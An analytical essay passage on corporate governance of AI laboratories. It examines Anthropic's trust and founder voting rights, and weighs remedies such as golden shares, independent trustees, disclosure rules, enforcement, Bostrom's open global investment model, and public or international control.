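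The founders may have wanted to protect the Trust as well as themselves. Once the shares were on the market, a hostile buyer could have tried to acquire enough of them to use the old failsafe. According to the prospectus, as reported by CNBC and relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the new structure could make an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors more difficult. But the founders could have protected the Trust from investors without keeping a way to overrule it themselves, so that power is better evidence that they wanted to keep control.

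Investors may have accepted the Trust's majority because the trustees had never publicly blocked anything. If so, their acceptance is weak evidence of how they would react if the trustees delayed a profitable model for a year. The trustees' restraint can't explain the founders' new share, though, because it gave the founders no visible reason to seek protection from the Trust.

Eager investors and determined founders explain most of what happened. Anthropic's case is therefore evidence that a company can raise large sums without its trustees losing their formal powers. It is weaker evidence about their practical authority, because the trustees have not publicly tried to use those powers against the company's commercial interests.

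Anthropic's suppliers may give the trustees more trouble than its stockholders do. The company has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. He puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $450 billion alone comes to $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so the money Anthropic held in June would cover two to three years of payments. About $221 billion is due to Google and Amazon, whose Class N shares carry no general voting rights. Anthropic would still owe this money if the directors chosen by the trustees held back a major model.

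## Proposals for making trustee control last

Anthropic's trustees have kept their formal powers while investors have been eager to buy shares. Lawyers, campaigners and officials have proposed ways to preserve such powers when investors are less eager. Most of them had much smaller companies in mind, so their proposals may cost more at a laboratory that needs tens of billions of dollars a year.

### A veto held by an outside body

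Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, is a common example of what these proposals aim to prevent. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) recounts how the company took tens of millions of dollars from venture capital funds and listed its shares in 2015. Two years later investors complained of poor sales growth, and the board replaced the chief executive with a former eBay manager. Etsy then disbanded the team that oversaw its social mission. Shareholders did very well out of the change, as the shares had risen by more than 2,100 percent by September 2021.

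The steward ownership movement tries to stop this by separating votes from profits. Purpose Foundation's *Steward-ownership*, a guide by one of the movement's main promoters, describes a design in which people close to the business hold 99 percent of the votes and an independent nonprofit holds the other 1 percent, known as a veto share or golden share. The nonprofit can't run the company, but nobody can abolish the arrangement without its consent.

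Thomas found two American companies with a golden share, the clothing manufacturer Ziel and Creative Action Network, which sells artists' designs. Ziel's version works like this:

| Shares | Who holds them | Votes | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A common | Founders, staff and other insiders | All ordinary votes | Generally none |
| Class B common | Directors and staff | None | A limited part of the profits |
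| Preferred | Investors | Consent to certain major changes only | Dividends and repayment at a fixed multiple |
| Golden share | An independent foundation | Vetoes only | None |

The foundation can veto any proposal to sell the company, change its stated public benefit or give votes to outsiders. The Purpose Foundation offers to hold shares that carry this veto, and its charter requires it to veto any sale, so its directors can't easily bargain the power away.

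A laboratory could use the same device to protect its trustees. The OpenAI Foundation's directors can give up their Class N shares after notifying California's attorney general. If an outside body also had to agree, investors would gain little by pressuring the directors alone. At Anthropic, such a veto would stop the founders and employees from joining together to overrule the Trust.

But a golden share gives no power over ordinary business decisions. Thomas points out that a manufacturer could switch to cheaper, dirtier suppliers without any vote. Similarly, a laboratory could halve the time it spends testing models without changing its charter. The veto would keep the trustees in office, but they would still have to act to prevent decisions like these.

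The main drawback is that investors may stay away. Ziel's founder, Marleen Vogelaar, said it took "a lot of time and energy" to find any, because many were reluctant to invest without votes. Lawyers' fees are another obstacle for small firms, and Triodos Bank's *Characteristics of steward-ownership* notes that EU countries have no dedicated legal form for steward ownership. A laboratory worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford the lawyers. It may also find investors more easily than Ziel did, as long as demand for its shares stays strong.

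### Trustees with their own staff and budget

An outside veto would not help if the trustees had come to think like the company's managers. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both. In the Danish data, foundations did best when no more than a quarter of their directors also sat on the company's board, which at OpenAI would mean no more than two people.

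Separating trustees from the company's board can leave them badly informed. OpenAI has partly addressed this by making Paul Christiano a non-voting observer on that board, so he hears its discussions without sharing responsibility for the company's profits.

Critics of the restructuring also wanted the Foundation to have full-time experts. Fifty specialists paid $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, about 0.1 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue. The delay could matter more than the expense, since a second team would need time with each model before its release. The company's executives should not be able to cut the experts' budget when they are unhappy with the experts' work. The OpenAI Foundation can sell shares to pay its experts, but the shares held by Anthropic's Trust earn nothing, so the Trust would need a long-term funding commitment from the company or from donors.

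Boards tend to choose people like themselves, and having outsiders help select trustees would address this. When OpenAI promised in May 2025 to keep its nonprofit in control, the law professor Jill Horwitz asked in Engadget who the directors would be and whether they would pick their own successors. In some steward-owned companies, a workers' council must confirm each new steward. This suits a laboratory less well, because its workers own shares. Scientific academies or a court could nominate some trustees instead. However, every extra approval takes time, and Anthropic's Trust has had trouble filling its seats even without this step.

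The golden-share charters also bar the people who use the veto from gaining from their decisions. A laboratory could apply the same rule to the directors its trustees elect, and bar them from holding stakes in the laboratory or its suppliers. This would rule out many people who understand AI, since they often own shares in AI companies. The laboratory could let them sell their shares before joining and pay them a fixed fee, but some would refuse.

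### Publishing documents and reasons

Aprill also complained that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company like OpenAI is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little. Brent Horton, a law professor, proposed in 2019 that all benefit corporations follow uniform disclosure rules. For trustees, the most useful disclosures would be the full trust agreement, the votes needed to amend it, and a short statement of reasons whenever they approve or oppose a major decision. If Anthropic's trustees had published a one-page statement in February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause, outsiders would know whether they had agreed.

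Publishing the trustees' reasons would cost little. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that complying with all the requirements of a stock market listing costs around $100 million a year for a company worth hundreds of billions (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). He worries more about giving sensitive information to competitors. Trustees could reduce that risk by publishing their reasons six months late, with technical details removed. They might write less honestly if they knew that staff and investors would read every word, but even a bland statement would show whether they had ever said no.

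### Someone who can enforce the purpose

A published promise binds trustees more strongly if someone can sue them over it. In 2016 the legal scholar Michael Hacker proposed letting state attorneys general oversee whether benefit corporations produce the benefits they promise. An attorney general could then represent the public's interest in Anthropic, as one already does for OpenAI's charity. Enforcement would still depend on an elected official, whose priorities may be local, as they were in the Hershey case.

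Wider standing would let others sue, such as employees or a nonprofit named in the law. But competitors might use the courts to slow each other down. Musk already owned a rival laboratory when he sued OpenAI in 2024. A court could reduce that risk by screening claims at the start and by ordering changes instead of awarding damages.

A dedicated supervisor, like Denmark's regulator of foundations but with technical staff, could act without waiting for a lawsuit. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement, in which an oversight board monitors a laboratory continuously or government representatives work inside it. He argues that ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI advanced quickly. Such a supervisor would have to keep the laboratories' secrets and compete with them for experts. It could also grow too friendly with the companies it watched.

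These remedies mostly need new laws, and Thomas quotes two advocates of reform who call the chances of such laws passing "dishearteningly small". But the terms of a Delaware purpose trust can already name an enforcer. Anthropic could give that role to an independent nonprofit, alongside the company and its stockholders, if those who control the trust's terms agreed.

### Money that leaves control alone

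None of these proposals removes the need for capital. The golden-share companies reduce it by paying investors back out of earnings, so nobody has to sell the company to give them a return. In one version, the company buys back its preferred shares at five times their original price and spends 30 percent of its after-tax earnings on this each year.

Suppose investors put in $10 million and the company earns $20 million a year after tax. It owes them five times their investment, or $50 million, and pays $6 million a year, so it finishes paying them in a little over eight years. Investors get nothing if the company earns nothing, so five times their money is too little for those who see less than a one-in-five chance of success. This kind of finance therefore suits a laboratory with a profitable product better than one that is just starting. The Purpose Foundation lists a lack of "aligned capital"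 as one of the three main hurdles to steward ownership even for ordinary businesses.

An endowment would be the simplest solution, and OpenAI's founders tried something similar with their $1 billion pledge. The endowment needed today is out of reach. Anthropic's cloud contracts alone will cost at least $45 billion a year, and a fund paying out 4 percent a year would need more than $1.1 trillion to cover them. A smaller reserve could still help the trustees refuse one bad offer.

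Governments could also supply computing power. In 2023 an American task force proposed a shared national facility for AI researchers costing $2.6 billion over six years, which is less than 1 percent of what Anthropic has agreed to pay for cloud services. A public facility large enough for a leading laboratory would cost taxpayers far more, and it would give the government the kind of influence that Microsoft had over OpenAI.

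The last option is to forbid trustees from trading control for funding. The golden shareholder's veto over giving outsiders votes already does part of this. A stricter charter would also ban contracts that tie funding to a restructuring, like OpenAI's of October 2024. Investors could then no longer demand control, but they could still decline to invest and leave a project unfunded. Trustees should therefore seek such a rule while investors are competing for shares, because they would give up little for it then and may be unable to get it later.

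### The objection to entrenchment

Rules that protect good trustees also protect bad ones. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made this case in 2017 against letting founders keep special voting shares forever. They argued that a founder's advantages as a leader tend to fade while the harm from being unable to replace him grows, and that he has strong reasons to keep control anyway. Thomas thinks the problem is worse with a golden share, because investors have no ordinary votes. Managers could choose friends as successors or raise their own pay, and the foundation could not veto either.

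A purpose can also go out of date. If OpenAI had entrenched its early promise to encourage publication, it might have had to share work that its founders thought dangerous.

One reply is to use the veto to entrench the trustees' powers but not the trustees themselves. They can serve fixed terms, and a court or enforcer can remove those who neglect their duty. This deals with lazy or dishonest trustees, but not with sincere ones who misjudge the risks.

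Bebchuk and Kastiel favour an expiry date that outside shareholders can vote to extend. For AI, that date might arrive just as the technology became most dangerous. Anthropic's original design instead raised, over time, the majority that stockholders needed to override the Trust. According to Morley and colleagues, the company would have more experience of the arrangement and a greater need for commitment as the threshold rose. This order is sensible because most design mistakes should show up early, but people would have to fix them before the threshold got too high.

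Thomas proposes that investors gain some power to correct the company if it misses agreed measures of its social purpose. A clothing maker can count its waste, but an AI laboratory that has had no disaster may have been either careful or lucky. The laboratory's measures would therefore have to cover its conduct, such as whether outsiders tested every model before release.

The objection is strongest against entrenching broad discretion over how to use AI. It is weaker against a veto on dangerous releases, because trustees who use a veto badly mostly cause delay. Delay can be harmful too, if a less careful rival takes the lead or patients wait longer for a useful drug, but it is usually reversible.

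### Shares for everyone

Bostrom's "Open Global Investment" would rely on ordinary property rights instead of a special group of trustees. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their host government, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. In one version there is a single company, and any one country's holdings would be limited to perhaps 20 percent. The host government would promise not to seize the company, and charities would ideally own a good part of it.

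Bostrom gives three main reasons. Courts and investors already understand shares, whereas a new institution might fail under pressure. Foreign powers that own part of a project have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Companies could adopt the model quickly, because it is close to how they are set up now. He presents it as an arrangement for the years before superintelligence, and says in his preamble that he does not hold this view with great conviction.

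He also argues that it would be fairer than control by one country. On a scale where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything, he estimates that world share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. However, votes could be much more concentrated than shares. In one of his examples, founders and other key parties hold shares with 1,000 votes each. If 1 in every 100 shares were of this type and the rest had one vote each, those shares would carry 91 percent of the votes.

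Wide ownership might make shareholders more careful, because they too would suffer from a disaster. In the earlier example, a company's owners expected to gain $9 billion from a release that would do $50 billion of expected damage to the world. They would oppose it if at least 18 percent of that damage fell on them. Savers around the world might together bear that much, but many would let fund managers vote for them. Ordinary company law may also require directors to accept a very high bid from someone they distrust, as the law professor Stavros Gadinis said of Twitter's sale to Musk in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

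*Open global investment comparisons and critique* collects other objections. The writer Wei Dai argues that the model rewards laboratory leaders and early investors for increasing the risk to everyone. Bostrom replies that it may be wrong to punish people financially for following existing incentives, and that blame is a better tool. Critics also doubt that governments would keep their promises to investors, and note that the model does nothing to bring about a pause. Bostrom accepts that a pause would need a different proposal.

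Bostrom may also expect too much of the courts. He writes that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission, but in Delaware they would first have to buy enough shares to qualify.

### Control by the founders

Founders know the technology and hear about problems early. Staff are also more likely to follow them than a part-time board, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. A founder whom shareholders can't outvote is free to delay a product. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's prospectus calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A group of seven is also safer than one person.

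But founders answer to almost nobody if they change their minds. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, objects that Anthropic's founders leave "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism" (Head Topics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*). Founder control also depends on particular people, who may quarrel, retire or die.

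### Public or international control

A government can raise money through taxes, so a public project would not have to please investors. It could also claim a mandate that no private trustee has. Some writers want an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, while others prefer an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

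Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* models its proposal on Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a global satellite network from the 1960s. Intelsat's member countries owned shares and had votes in proportion to their investment and use, while a second chamber gave each country one vote. The proposal mainly aims to create a monopoly on developing AGI and to protect against the leading country sliding into dictatorship. If the monopoly worked, it would remove the competitive pressure that other remedies leave in place.

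Bostrom objects that governments would take years to agree, that staff from many countries would make secrets hard to keep, and that today's AI companies would resist. Intelsat did not achieve a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and its allies built their own system. Intelsat also became a private company in 2001.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee public oversight. Only a handful of members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice-President Harry Truman learnt of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died and he became president.
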